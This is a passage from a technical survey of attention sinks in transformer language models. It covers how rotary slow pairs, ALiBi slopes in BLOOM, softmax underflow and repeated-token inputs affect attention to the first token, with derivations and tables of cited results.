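Rotation strengthens the sink at first, because it turns the query towards the BOS key and away from the ordinary keys. BOS still has a clear lead at 8,000 tokens. Gemma's heads have 256 coordinates, so the scores are divided by 16 before softmax. Even after this division, this one pair alone would make a query 8,000 tokens after BOS place about 40% of its attention there, despite 8,000 competing tokens. At 12,000 tokens the advantage is gone, and at 16,000 an ordinary token at the same distance scores far higher than BOS.

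Most of BOS's lead comes from the other tokens' low scores. At distance zero, BOS is ahead by 110.4 points, and it would still be ahead by 85.5 if its key had length zero. A short key is therefore not a disadvantage when the ordinary keys point away from the queries.

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, found this arrangement more widely in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. In a typical head, the keys form one tight cluster and the queries another, and the average dot product between them is negative. The first token's key lies near the origin, so its dot product with any query is close to zero, which is higher than those of the other keys. Wertheimer and colleagues emphasise the key's short length, whereas Gu and colleagues emphasise its angle. In the Gemma head, the key has both the short length and the favourable angle, and the angle accounts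 for about a quarter of its lead over the other keys.

Their measurements also match the long-range failure shown in the table. Within the training length, rotation pushed keys and queries further apart on average. The average dot product began to rise only past the training length, which was 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two models. In a Llama head they plotted at about 64,000 tokens, the key and query clusters overlapped. Wertheimer and colleagues argue that this is why rotary models break down on overlong inputs, because ordinary tokens start to outscore the sink by accident.

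### Slow pairs in other heads and models

Large values in slow pairs are common, and the Gemma head is one example. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of queries and keys in each pair of Gemma 7B, using ten Shakespeare quotations. Lengths were greatest in the slow pairs, and individual heads often had narrow bands of pairs with very large lengths. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The value vectors, which are not rotated, had no such pattern in either model.

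*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) likewise reports concentrated large values in rotary models but not in OPT-2.7B, which has no rotary encoding. OPT models also have attention sinks, so rotary models seem to use these bands to maintain a sink, but sinks in general don't seem to require them. However, long vectors show only that a pair could strongly affect the score. Barbero and colleagues think many of the bands carry information about meaning, and the sink is just one possible use.

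In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) predicts that the large values will be in the pairs that don't complete a full circle within the context length. In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, these are about 30% of pairs but contain at least 92% of the unusually long keys.

The explanation is that faster pairs repeatedly return to the same angle, so a head that should attend to nearby tokens would also give high scores to some distant ordinary tokens. A slow pair lowers those scores if its contribution becomes more negative with distance. In the Gemma head, the contribution for ordinary keys follows this pattern, falling from −85.5 to about −140 before rising again.

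The sink is the exception to this penalty. In one Phi-1 head, Jonasson plotted the keys of more than 800 tokens in the pair of dimensions with the largest values. Only the keys of the end-of-text token at position 1 and the first line break, at position 205, had a positive dot product with the average query, and both tokens were sinks. The pair turns through less than half a circle over Phi-1's 2,048 tokens.

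*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) indirectly tested whether models need the faster pairs at long range. It removed each pair's contribution to the score at distances beyond one full turn of that pair. Without retraining, four of five models did better on average on tasks with inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B improved most, from 35.7 to 40.0. If sinks in these models depended on fast pairs, the change would have removed the sink's advantage for distant queries and probably hurt performance.

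The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw its score fall from 38.2 to 35.2. Du and colleagues tried several remedies, including further training, but none restored the original performance. In one of the model's heads, a pair that rotates once every 571 tokens helped retrieve a fact from the middle of a 32,000-token text, nearly 30 turns away. Fast pairs can therefore carry some long-range signals, and the model's sinks might use them too.

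### Traces of absolute position

Traces of absolute position that remain in rotary models might also help a distant query attend to the first token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measures these traces by predicting attention scores from distance alone, then adding the two tokens' positions as predictors. In Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, the positions explain a further 1.4% to 1.8% of the variation in scores, averaged over heads.

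Absolute position matters mostly at the start of the text. It explains a further 25% to 31% of the variation for queries at positions 1 to 5, but only about 0.3% for those after position 200. Distant queries therefore probably attend to the first token because its key matches almost any query, rather than because they carry information about how far away it is.

The sink accounts for part of this trace. The paper removed the causal mask from Llama-3.2-3B and measured how much of the trace remained for the first five queries. Replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token reduced the remainder by 40%. But without the mask, the first token can attend to later ones and no longer has its usual hidden state, so the 40% figure may not apply to the model in normal use.

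The heads that attend most to the sink don't seem to carry most of the trace. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off 52 of them reduced the trace by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

The paper attributes most of the trace to the growing number of terms in the softmax denominator. That can't be the direct cause, because the paper measured scores before softmax. The mask can affect those scores only through the hidden states that earlier layers produce.

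### Partial rotation and rescaled frequencies

If slow pairs maintain the sink, moving the first key by a few dozen positions should make little difference, as Kiya and colleagues found in most of their models. With base 10,000, a shift of 63 positions turns pair 49 by only 0.06 radians, so their experiment is weak evidence about distances of thousands of tokens. Shifting the key by several thousand positions would be a much stronger test, and the sink should weaken once the slow pairs have turned far enough.

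Many methods for extending a model's context slow the rotation, either by raising the base or by rescaling the frequencies, and this should also extend the sink's reach. If the Gemma pair rotated at a quarter of its speed, the distances in its table would be four times longer, so BOS would have the same lead at 32,000 tokens that it now has at 8,000.

There appears to be no controlled test of this prediction. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with bases of 10,000 and 500,000, but compared them only by perplexity on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The higher base was slightly better on Wikipedia (4.449 against 4.463) and slightly worse on a collection of instructions (6.459 against 6.443). *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* attributes Qwen's weaker position traces to rescaled frequencies. However, it compares different released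 models, as did the earlier work on sink patterns in Llama and Qwen, so other differences between the models could be the cause.

Partial rotation, which leaves some coordinates unrotated, should help even more. Those coordinates contribute the same amount at any distance, so a sink that used them would have no maximum range. Wertheimer and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that without rotation, the clusters of keys and queries in their models stayed mostly unchanged as texts grew longer. They also trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in which only some coordinates rotated, all at high frequencies. These models handled inputs beyond their training length better than earlier methods that need no extra tuning.

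Barbero and colleagues tried a different version, in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate. Perplexity was 4.441 on Wikipedia, the best of the variants they tested, and 6.442 on the instructions, practically the same as with full rotation. The gains are small, and the test texts didn't exceed the training length, within which the slow pairs already work well. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) also studies partial rotation, with as little as about 10% of each head's coordinates rotated, but it focuses on performance and convergence in training.

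Unrotated coordinates don't necessarily replace rotary ones in producing the sink. In Phi-1, half of each head's coordinates are unrotated, yet a slow rotary pair still separates the sinks from the other tokens in the head that Jonasson examined. Jonasson ignored the unrotated half, so it may contribute as well. To settle the question, researchers would need to train models that differ only in how many coordinates they rotate, then measure attention to the first token from queries well beyond the training length.

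## ALiBi in BLOOM: distance penalties and the heads that sink

In a rotary model, slowly rotating pairs of dimensions can preserve the first token's advantage across distances of thousands of tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, whose penalty keeps growing with distance, and training can't reduce the penalty because the slopes are fixed. To remain a sink, the first token needs a content score (the scaled dot product of query and key, before the penalty) high enough to offset the penalty.

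### What a sink costs at each slope

In BLOOM models with 16 heads per layer, head h (numbered 0 to 15) has the slope 2^(−(h+1)/2). The slopes fall from 0.7071 in head 0 to 0.0039 (1/256) in head 15, and half of them are below 0.05. Press and colleagues chose this kind of schedule after trying about ten sets of slopes by hand. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0. They also tried training the slopes, but those models performed poorly on texts longer than the training length.

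Suppose the first token is d tokens before the query and has a content score of c, while every other token has a content score of 0. With slope m, the first token's final score is c − md. The other tokens are at distances 0 to d − 1, so the first token gets half the attention when:

exp(c − md) = 1 + exp(−m) + exp(−2m) + … + exp(−(d−1)m)

The right-hand side is a geometric series, which gives:

c = md + ln[(1 − exp(−md)) / (1 − exp(−m))]

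The first term offsets the penalty, and the second offsets the competition from the other tokens. Without a penalty, c is simply ln d.

| Head | Slope | Score needed at distance 100 | Score needed at distance 1,000 | Distance at which a score of 10 is just enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7071 | 71.4 | 708 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.9 | 501 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.1768 | 19.5 | 179 | 46 |
| 8 | 0.0442 | 7.5 | 47.3 | 155 |
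| 9 | 0.0313 | 6.6 | 34.7 | 209 |
| 12 | 0.0110 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 497 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 1,143 |
| No penalty | 0 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 22,026 |

Whether the first token draws attention despite the distance penalty depends on how far its content score exceeds the others', so shifting every content score by the same amount makes no difference. In a text of one repeated token, the content scores are equal, and the penalty alone sets BLOOM's attention weights.

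The slow pair in the Gemma head described earlier gives BOS a lead of about 7 points after scaling. With that lead, head 15 would give BOS 90% of its attention at distance 100 but only 8% at distance 1,000. Head 9 would give it 61% at distance 100 and almost none at 1,000. A head without a distance penalty would give it 92% at distance 100 and 52% at 1,000.

ALiBi models should therefore have their sinks mainly in the heads with shallow slopes, and even those sinks should weaken as the text gets longer.

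### Which heads sink in BLOOM

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) surveyed every head in four BLOOM models, using the same average as the sink rate but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The slopes in the table follow from the head numbers.

| Model | Heads per layer | Heads above the threshold | Where they concentrate | Slopes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
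| BLOOM-560m | 16 | 44% | Heads 9–15 | 0.031 to 0.0039 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 16 | 36% | Heads 9–15 | 0.031 to 0.0039 |
| BLOOM-3b | 32 | 38% | Heads 20–30 | 0.026 to 0.0046 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 32 | 31% | Heads 21–30 | 0.022 to 0.0046 |

The sinks are in the heads with shallow slopes, as the distance-penalty calculation predicts. This is stronger evidence than most comparisons between released models, because heads in the same layer share training data and input. Before training, they differ only in their slopes and random starting weights. The sinks cluster in the same part of the slope schedule in all four models, whereas their head numbers would vary across layers and models if slopes didn't matter.

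The penalty may have more effect on which heads sink than on how many do. That would fit the results of Gu and colleagues, whose small ALiBi model had a sink rate of 20.78%, close to the rates for rotary encoding and NoPE.

Shallower slopes don't always mean more sinks. In the 32-head models, the cluster stops at head 30, although head 31 has the smallest penalty, with a slope of 1/256. A head with the same slope is part of the cluster in the 16-head models. One possible reason is that the shallowest heads are useful for something else. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Attention Goes Blind* that very shallow heads act as retrieval heads, which look up specific information far back in the text.

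Head 5 of BLOOM-1b7 has a fairly steep slope of 0.125. Across the 18 layers Schallon examined, its average attention to the first token ranged from 0.17 to 0.67, and it passed the threshold in four. At that slope, a content score of 10 supports a sink for up to about 63 tokens, so a short prompt could explain these values. The values also weaken Schallon's claim that heads cluster near 0 or above 0.8. Such clustering would make the choice of threshold unimportant.

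Schallon does not report the prompt length or how attention changed with distance, so the survey leaves the second prediction untested. A direct test would compare, for each head, how much attention the first token gets from a query 100 tokens into a text and from one 1,000 tokens in.

The survey also can't show why steep heads have fewer sinks. They may be unable to sustain a sink or may not need one. If all content scores are equal, head 0 gives 51% of its attention to the current token, while head 15 spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens. A steep head therefore already has a default target, the current token. But that token's value vector isn't necessarily short, so attending to it may not keep the head's output near zero, as attending to a sink does.

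Schallon then reset the query, key and value weights of the collapsed heads in BLOOM-1b7 and retrained only those heads, leaving the slopes unchanged. This raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 held-out prompts.

### Why the survey blames the wrong slopes

Schallon attributes the sinks to the steepest slopes, but the survey found the opposite. The paper states that heads with higher numbers have steeper slopes, but its slope table lists 0.7071 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 points in head 0 and 0.39 in head 15.

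Schallon also gets the direction of the penalty wrong, arguing that head 15 favours the first token because that token has no penalty, while a token about 100 positions later has a penalty of 0.39. ALiBi's penalty grows with distance from the query, not from the start of the text, so the first token always has the largest penalty of any token the query can attend to.

BLOOM's code may have encouraged this misreading, because it contains no explicit subtraction. The implementation by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and maintains open models, multiplies each head's slope by the position of the key and adds the result to the score. This is equivalent to ALiBi's usual formula, because:

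−m(i − j) = mj − mi

For a given query, mi is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it and only mj affects the weights.

In the earlier example of "The cat sat down" with a slope of 1/2, the code would add 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to the scores for "down". Every score is 1.5 higher than under the usual formula, so the weights are identical. The first token's bias of zero is the lowest in the row, and the term favours recent tokens.

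The distance-penalty calculation implies that shallower slopes would make distant sinks easier to sustain. Someone who mistakenly believed that steep slopes cause the sinks would expect the same change to remove them.

### When distant weights become zero

In steep heads, the attention weights of distant tokens can underflow, meaning they become so small that the computer stores them as zero. Schröder and colleagues call these heads partially blind. If all content scores are zero, underflow begins at a distance of 124 tokens in the steepest head of a 16-head model and at 22,358 tokens in the shallowest.

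These distances correspond to a score of about −87, where the number format starts to lose precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the exponential reaches zero at about −92, the threshold Schröder and colleagues give in their text. With that threshold, the distances would be 131 and 23,601 tokens. Real content scores would also change these distances.

Schröder and colleagues checked for underflow in three released models: BLOOM-560M, Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-7B. Falcon has 64 heads per layer, and its expected distances range from 95 to 22,358 tokens. MPT limits the size of the penalty, and its expected distances range from 10 to 2,000 tokens. It predicts text much worse once its first tokens have been evicted.

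On documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the share of zero weights closely followed the prediction. For a 16-head model, the predicted share is 36.6% for a query 2,048 tokens into the text. Perplexity rose sharply in all three models, starting at about 1.5 times the training length, but was not clearly related to the share of zero weights.

Underflow probably doesn't explain which BLOOM heads have sinks, although the two match in the 16-head models. In those models, attention weights on distant tokens underflow to zero within the training length of 2,048 tokens in heads 0 to 8, but not in heads 9 to 15, where the sinks are. However, at a distance of 2,000 tokens, head 9 would need a content score of about 66 to give the first token half its attention, so the penalty rules out a sink at that distance long before underflow does. The match also fails in the 32-head models, where heads 18 and up avoid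 underflow but the sinks start at head 20 or 21.

Underflow probably adds little to the effect of the penalty. At a score of −87, a token's weight is about 10^−38 of the weight of a token with a score of zero, too little to affect the output even if the computer stored it exactly. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the difference may matter more in training, where a non-zero weight carries a small learning signal. But the signal for changing a token's score is proportional to its weight, so it would also be negligible.

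#### Training with different slopes

To separate underflow from other effects of long texts, Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters and nine heads per layer on 20 billion tokens. They used a training length of 2,048 and ran each setup with three random seeds.

They also tested two kinds of retrieval. In the passphrase test, the model had to repeat a phrase given at the start of the text, before a stretch of filler. In the hidden-code test, it had to repeat a code placed inside an ordinary document. The scores below summarise accuracy over distances within the training length, and the maximum is 1. The slope ranges follow from the distances at which the heads can no longer attend to earlier tokens.

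| Setup | Slopes | Heads go blind at | Validation loss | Passphrase | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.68 to 0.17 | 128–512 tokens | 2.994 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Safe | 0.043 to 0.021 | 2,048–4,096 tokens | 2.876 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Wide | 5.5 to 0.021 | 16–4,096 tokens | 2.853 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Default ALiBi | 0.71 to 0.0039 | 124–22,358 tokens | 2.846 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Rotary | none | not applicable | 2.842 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

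The steep model had the highest loss, but avoiding underflow didn't improve on the default. The safe model, whose heads can all reach across the full training length, was slightly better at recalling the passphrase but much worse at finding the hidden code. Its slopes span a narrow range, so it lacks both the steep heads that focus on nearby tokens and the shallowest heads of the default schedule.

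A further setup tested the effect of underflow more directly by keeping the default slopes but capping the penalty at 87 points, so that the penalty could not cause underflow. Its validation loss was 2.847, compared with 2.846 for the default. It scored 0.87 on the passphrase test and 0.65 on the hidden-code test, both slightly below the default and within the variation between seeds. *When Attention Goes Blind* concludes that underflow can substantially impair retrieval, but this result suggests that the slopes cause most of the impairment.

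Schröder and colleagues didn't measure sinks in these models. Even the shallowest head in the steep-slope model would need a content score of about 172 to give the first token half its attention at distance 1,000, so the model must have almost no long-range sinks at the first position. Comparing its attention maps with the default model's would show where the surplus attention goes instead. The difference in loss between the two models can't measure the value of a sink, because steep slopes also cut heads off from useful distant tokens.

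Another setup, which made the penalty proportional to the logarithm of distance (plus one), should have the opposite effect. A head with slope 1/2 would need a content score of only 7.6 at distance 1,000, instead of 501, so sinks should be able to form in steep heads as well as shallow ones. This setup raised the passphrase score beyond the training length from 0.08 to 0.77 but lowered the hidden-code score within that length from 0.68 to 0.41.

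The steep model's passphrase score of 0.84 is surprisingly high, since none of its heads can normally attend more than 512 tokens back. The information probably moved through intermediate tokens over several layers.

### Influence across layers

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how information travels between tokens across layers. It analyses a simplified network with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks. Multiplying the attention matrices of all the network's layers gives the share of each token's final state that comes from each input token, whether directly or through other tokens.

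Wu and colleagues prove that with a causal mask and no position encoding, the first token's share of each token's state approaches 100% as layers are added. If three tokens always attend evenly to themselves and all earlier tokens, the first token's share of the third token's state is 33% after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. The share grows because each layer mixes more information from earlier tokens into the second and third, while the first token attends only to itself.

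ALiBi's penalty works against this accumulation. In a network of t + 1 layers that all have slope m, the share of a token x positions back is, up to constant factors:

share(x) ≈ C(t + x, x) exp(−mx)

The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the ways to divide a distance of x tokens among the layers. Each of these routes covers the same total distance, so its total penalty is mx whether the information moves in one long jump or many short ones. The number of routes grows with distance and with each extra layer.

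The share is largest at a distance of about:

x* = t / (exp(m) − 1)

With one layer, t is 0 and the most recent token has the largest share. With 24 layers, the depth of BLOOM-1b7, the peak is about 22 tokens back for a slope of 0.7071, 35 for 1/2, 725 for 1/32 and 5,877 for 1/256. The distance for 1/256 is longer than BLOOM's training texts, so the first token would have the largest share for every query in them. BLOOM mixes 16 slopes in each layer, so these figures illustrate the trend but don't describe the model.

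Wu and colleagues tested the theory in small networks that had to find the label of a matching item among eight. In the training data, the right answer appeared at each position equally often. In the tests, the same item appeared at the first and last positions with different labels, and only one label counted as correct. The table gives the accuracy when the first label was correct minus the accuracy when the last was correct, so a positive number means the network favored the first position. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, as in ordinary transformers.

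| Encoding | 2 layers | 6 layers | 2 layers, residual | 6 layers, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| ALiBi-style penalty | −0.073 | 0.014 | −0.164 | 0.087 |
| Rotary | −0.002 | 0.044 | 0.394 | 0.436 |

With the distance penalty, two-layer networks favoured the last position and six-layer networks favoured the first, as the theory predicts. Rotary encoding counteracted the mask less, as Wu and colleagues also expected, because slowly rotating pairs of dimensions reduce distant scores only gradually. The theory leaves out residual connections and is less reliable for networks that have them. In those networks, the preference for the first position weakened with depth when there was no positional encoding.

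### Why influence is not the same as a sink

Wu and colleagues relate their theorems to attention sinks, but influence can accumulate without a sink, as in the even-attention model discussed for NoPE. In the three-token example, the first token supplies 79% of the third token's state after three layers, even though the third token never places more than a third of its attention on the first.

A sink can also have little real influence, because its value vector often has a small norm. The product of attention matrices leaves out the value vectors, so it still counts the attention to the sink in full.

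In the theory's single-layer result, a token's weight at distance d lies between two constants multiplied by exp(−md). The constants depend on how large the content scores can be. A content-score lead of 10 points multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 22,000, and a large enough constant allows for that. The result therefore doesn't rule a sink in or out either, because it doesn't establish whether training has given the first token a content score high enough to overcome the distance penalty.

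In BLOOM, the sinks concentrate in the heads with shallow slopes. Accumulated influence also can't explain this pattern, because all heads in a layer receive the same hidden states, with the same accumulated influence from the first token.

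## Sequences of one repeated token

When a text contains only one repeated token, such as "the the the the", only the position encoding and the causal mask can distinguish one position from another. In BLOOM, Llama and NoPE models, every copy has the same hidden state in every layer, so the first copy can't stand out. In GPT-2, the first copy does stand out because each copy gets a different position vector.

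### Why the copies stay identical

Gu and colleagues prove the equality one layer at a time, for a text with no BOS token. Under NoPE, rotary encoding and ALiBi, every copy enters the first layer with the same hidden state, the embedding x. Now suppose that all the copies still share one hidden state when they enter some later layer. Each head computes a token's value from its hidden state alone, so every copy has the same value v. The attention output of copy t is then:

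weight(t, 1) v + … + weight(t, t) v = [weight(t, 1) + … + weight(t, t)] v = v

Rotary encoding and ALiBi change the individual weights but not their sum, which is always 1. Each head therefore produces the same output for every copy. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so the copies enter the next layer with the same hidden state. The same argument applies to every later layer.

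Such a model also makes the same next-token prediction after 60 copies of "the" as after one, apart from rounding errors, so it can't count the copies. Adding a BOS token would make counting possible, as in the NoPE construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues.

The proof fails at its first step when position vectors are added, because copy t then starts as x + p(t), which differs at each position. The position-vector swaps in GPT2-XL showed that the sink follows p(1).

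### Where the attention goes

Identical hidden states don't imply even attention, because the encoding can still favour some distances over others. With identical tokens, the score depends only on the distance d between query and key, so it can be written as f(d). *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* derives the weights that follow from such a score:

weight(i, j) = exp f(i − j) / [exp f(0) + exp f(1) + … + exp f(i − 1)]

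This is exact for identical tokens but only approximate in ordinary text, where scores also depend on content. The weights still depend on the query's absolute position through the number of terms in the denominator, but this doesn't affect the output, because any set of weights that sums to 1 produces the same v.

| Scheme | f(d), up to a constant | Weight from query t on the token d places back |
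|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 0 | 1/t |
| ALiBi, slope m | −md | exp(−md) [1 − exp(−m)] / [1 − exp(−mt)] |
| Rotary | Varies between −ξ and ξ | At most exp(2ξ) / [exp(2ξ) + t − 1] |

Under ALiBi, the weights decay geometrically with distance, so the first token always gets the least attention. With a slope of 1/256, the 64th copy gives about 1.8% of its attention to itself and about 1.4% to the first copy, compared with 1.6% each under even attention. With a slope of 1/2, the 64th copy gives 39% to itself and practically nothing to the first.

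For rotary encoding, ξ is the length of the query times the length of the key, after scaling. Every score lies between −ξ and ξ, so the bound describes the most favourable case, in which one token scores ξ and all the others score −ξ. The bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows, but slowly if ξ is large. At 64 tokens, it is 10% for ξ = 1 and 86% for ξ = 3, so the bound alone can't rule out a sink in a text of that length.

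Measurements by Kiya and colleagues suggest that real rotary models spread their attention nearly evenly over texts of one repeated token. Even attention would give the first token an average weight of 0.21 in a 16-token text and 0.13 in a 32-token text. At 16 tokens, between 75% and 96% of heads in the five models tested gave the first token an average weight above 0.2, but fewer than 1% gave it more than 0.3. At 32 tokens, fewer than 1% gave it more than 0.2.

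#### The proof for T5-style encoding

Gu and colleagues also offer a proof that a T5-style relative encoding produces no sink on repeated tokens, but the proof relies on their printed formula, which adds the bucket number instead of a learned number. They also describe this bias as never increasing with distance, although bucket numbers do increase.

The conclusion is still correct for long texts under the real T5 scheme. The copies have identical hidden states, since the bias changes only the attention weights. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) says that all distances beyond 128 share one learned bias, so distant copies get equal weights. A query at position 1,129 can therefore give each of the first 1,000 copies at most 0.1% of its attention. In a text of under about 130 tokens, however, a head whose learned bias rose steeply with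 distance could still favour the first copy.

### Sink rates on natural, random and repeated text

Gu and colleagues tested four released models on natural text, on random tokens from the vocabulary, and on one random token repeated. The table gives the sink rate at position 1 for 64-token sequences, with a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | Encoding | Natural | Random | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
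| GPT2-XL | Learned absolute | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | Rotary | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Most heads in every model still have a sink at the first token when the text is random. The sinks in the rotary models therefore depend on the tokens differing from one another, not on the text being meaningful. GPT2-XL loses only about 15 points between natural and repeated text because its position vectors still mark the first token.

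Fu and colleagues extended the comparison to ALiBi, using attention maps instead of sink rates. On repeated tokens, GPT-2 kept its sink, while Llama 2 and BLOOM lost theirs. In those two models, as the formulas predict, the attention weights were even apart from the gradual decline with distance that their encodings impose.

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, is an exception. It uses rotary encoding but kept its sink on repeated tokens. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a learned term that GPT-OSS adds to the softmax denominator, which acts like an extra token. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than 1, so the equality proof no longer applies.

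Suppose that every copy has a score of s and the extra term is exp b. The weights on the real tokens at position t then sum to:

t exp s / (t exp s + exp b) = t / [t + exp(b − s)]

If b is two points higher than s, this total is 0.12 at position 1, 0.58 at position 10 and 0.90 at position 64. The attention output is v multiplied by this total, so its length grows with position, and later layers can distinguish positions even when all the tokens are the same. Sigmoid attention without normalisation should also produce different outputs at different positions, because the sum of its weights changes with the number of tokens.

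### Every copy resembles a first token

Judging by their hidden states, the models probably still produce sinks despite a sink rate of zero. If all copies of the token have the same hidden state as the first, and the first token normally develops massive activations, then every copy should develop them.

Kiya and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B the sink-like state had spread to all copies of the repeated token. Because the copies drew attention equally, none received most of it.

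Fu and colleagues provide matching evidence from Qwen3-4B, which uses rotary encoding, and BLOOM. They measured the lengths of queries, keys and values in the opening words of a fairy tale ("Once upon a time…") and in a text that repeated the word "sink":

| Model and vector | First token, natural text | Later tokens, natural text | Copies in repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, query | 1.46 | 6.07–8.20 | 1.46 |
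| Qwen3-4B, key | 3.07 | 4.37–5.78 | 3.05–3.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, value | 0.46 | 2.61–4.75 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM, query | 6.12 | 7.48–9.26 | 6.10 |
| BLOOM, key | 13.00 | 13.55–15.74 | 12.98 |
| BLOOM, value | 0.15 | 4.97–8.75 | 0.13 |

On every measure, the copies resemble the first token of the natural text rather than its later tokens, most strikingly in their value vectors. In BLOOM, the first token's value vector is at least 33 times shorter than any later token's, and the copies' value vectors are just as short. A head that averages them adds almost nothing to the hidden state. A sink normally has the same effect by taking most of the attention.

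The lengths don't show whether the vectors also point in the same direction, and each text is a single 15-token example. But the equality proof guarantees that the copies match one another, and they start from the same position as the fairy tale's first word, where nearly any token can become a sink.

### Adding one different token

If identical values spread the sink-like state, a different token should end it for the tokens after it. Kiya and colleagues tested this by placing one different token first, second or third in a text of otherwise identical tokens. For each arrangement, they generated 100 texts of 64 tokens, with randomly chosen tokens and no BOS token. The table shows the sink rate at position 1 for a threshold of 0.3.

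| Model | All identical | Different token first | Different token second | Different token third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.00% | 77.54% | 79.55% | 68.29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00% | 77.40% | 80.42% | 68.76% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 54.82% | 54.04% | 41.79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00% | 15.48% | 15.68% | 7.37% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the two Llama models and Qwen2-7B, one different token was enough to restore the sink, regardless of which tokens the researchers drew. In Llama-3.2-3B, the massive activations occurred at the positions before the different token, or at position 1 if that token came first, and subsided afterwards. This fits the unmixed-output explanation, because a token's output stays unmixed until it can attend to a different value.

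When a different token comes third, positions 1 and 2 hold identical tokens with identical hidden states, so they should share the sink. Two equal sinks can hardly both pass a threshold of 0.5, and at that threshold the sink rate at position 1 in Llama-2-7B was only 8.43%, compared with 65.29% when the different token came second.

The effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-1B. Kiya and colleagues don't establish why, but suggest that it may depend on how similar the two tokens' values are.

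Text length may also matter. With the different token first, Pythia-1B had a sink rate of 62.19% in texts of 16 tokens, 8.70% at 32 and 0.55% at 64. Mistral's rate fell from 66.84% at 16 tokens to 3.85% at 256, while Llama-2-7B's fell only from 89.31% to 73.06%. Part of the decline comes from the measure, which gives the first token a higher average in short texts. But the different token's share of the mixture also shrinks as the number of copies grows. Later copies may therefore return to the sink-like state and draw attention away from position 1, possibly sooner in Pythia and Mistral than in Llama. In short examples from Pythia, the repeated tokens did receive more attention than the different token and the one just after it.

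### Long runs of copies after other text

Yona and colleagues prove that later copies do return to that state if the run is long enough. Their theorem concerns a text with k initial tokens of any kind, including BOS, followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the last copy's hidden state approaches the one that the token would have if it were the entire input. For one layer, the difference between the two attention outputs is at most:

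2rk exp(δ) / n

Here r is the length of the longest value vector, and δ depends on how far apart the scores can be. The bound is small only when n is large compared with exp δ. For example, if a single initial token scores 4 points higher than every copy, it still gets 35% of the attention after 100 copies, but only 5% after 1,000.

The proof assumes that the encoding has a bounded effect on the scores. ALiBi doesn't meet this assumption because its penalty has no limit, although Yona and colleagues say that essentially all encodings in use do. But ALiBi should make the copies converge faster, because it reduces the weight of the initial tokens exponentially with distance.

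In Llama-2-7B, the convergence was clear in the first attention layer after 500 copies. Long runs of copies also activated the feed-forward units that amplify the first token, and switching those units off reduced the hidden-state norms of both the copies and BOS. The number of copies needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in Llama-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Yona and colleagues also explain why the first attention layer of Llama-2-7B treats a repeated token like the first token. Its queries and keys are nearly perpendicular when they come from the same token, so its heads attend more to different tokens. The first token has no different tokens to attend to, and a token in a long run of copies has hardly any. The layer in effect detects when a position can attend to only one kind of token, which in ordinary text happens only at the first position.

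Some tokens, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", didn't become sinks in Llama-2-7B when repeated. According to the theorem, their hidden states should also approach those of a token that stands alone, and nearly every token develops massive activations when alone. These tokens may need more copies than the experiment used, or more than the model's context can hold.

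## Removing the beginning-of-sequence token

Deleting the BOS token from the input leaves the sink almost intact in Llama models but nearly removes it from the first position in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Both use rotary encoding, so the encoding can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from how BOS was used in training each model.

### Llama and Mistral without BOS

Peng and colleagues ran three Llama models and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on web texts of up to 64 tokens, with and without BOS. They calculated the sink rate at position 1 over all layers and again from layer 3 onward. The table's rates for layers 1 and 2 are calculated from those two figures and each model's number of layers.

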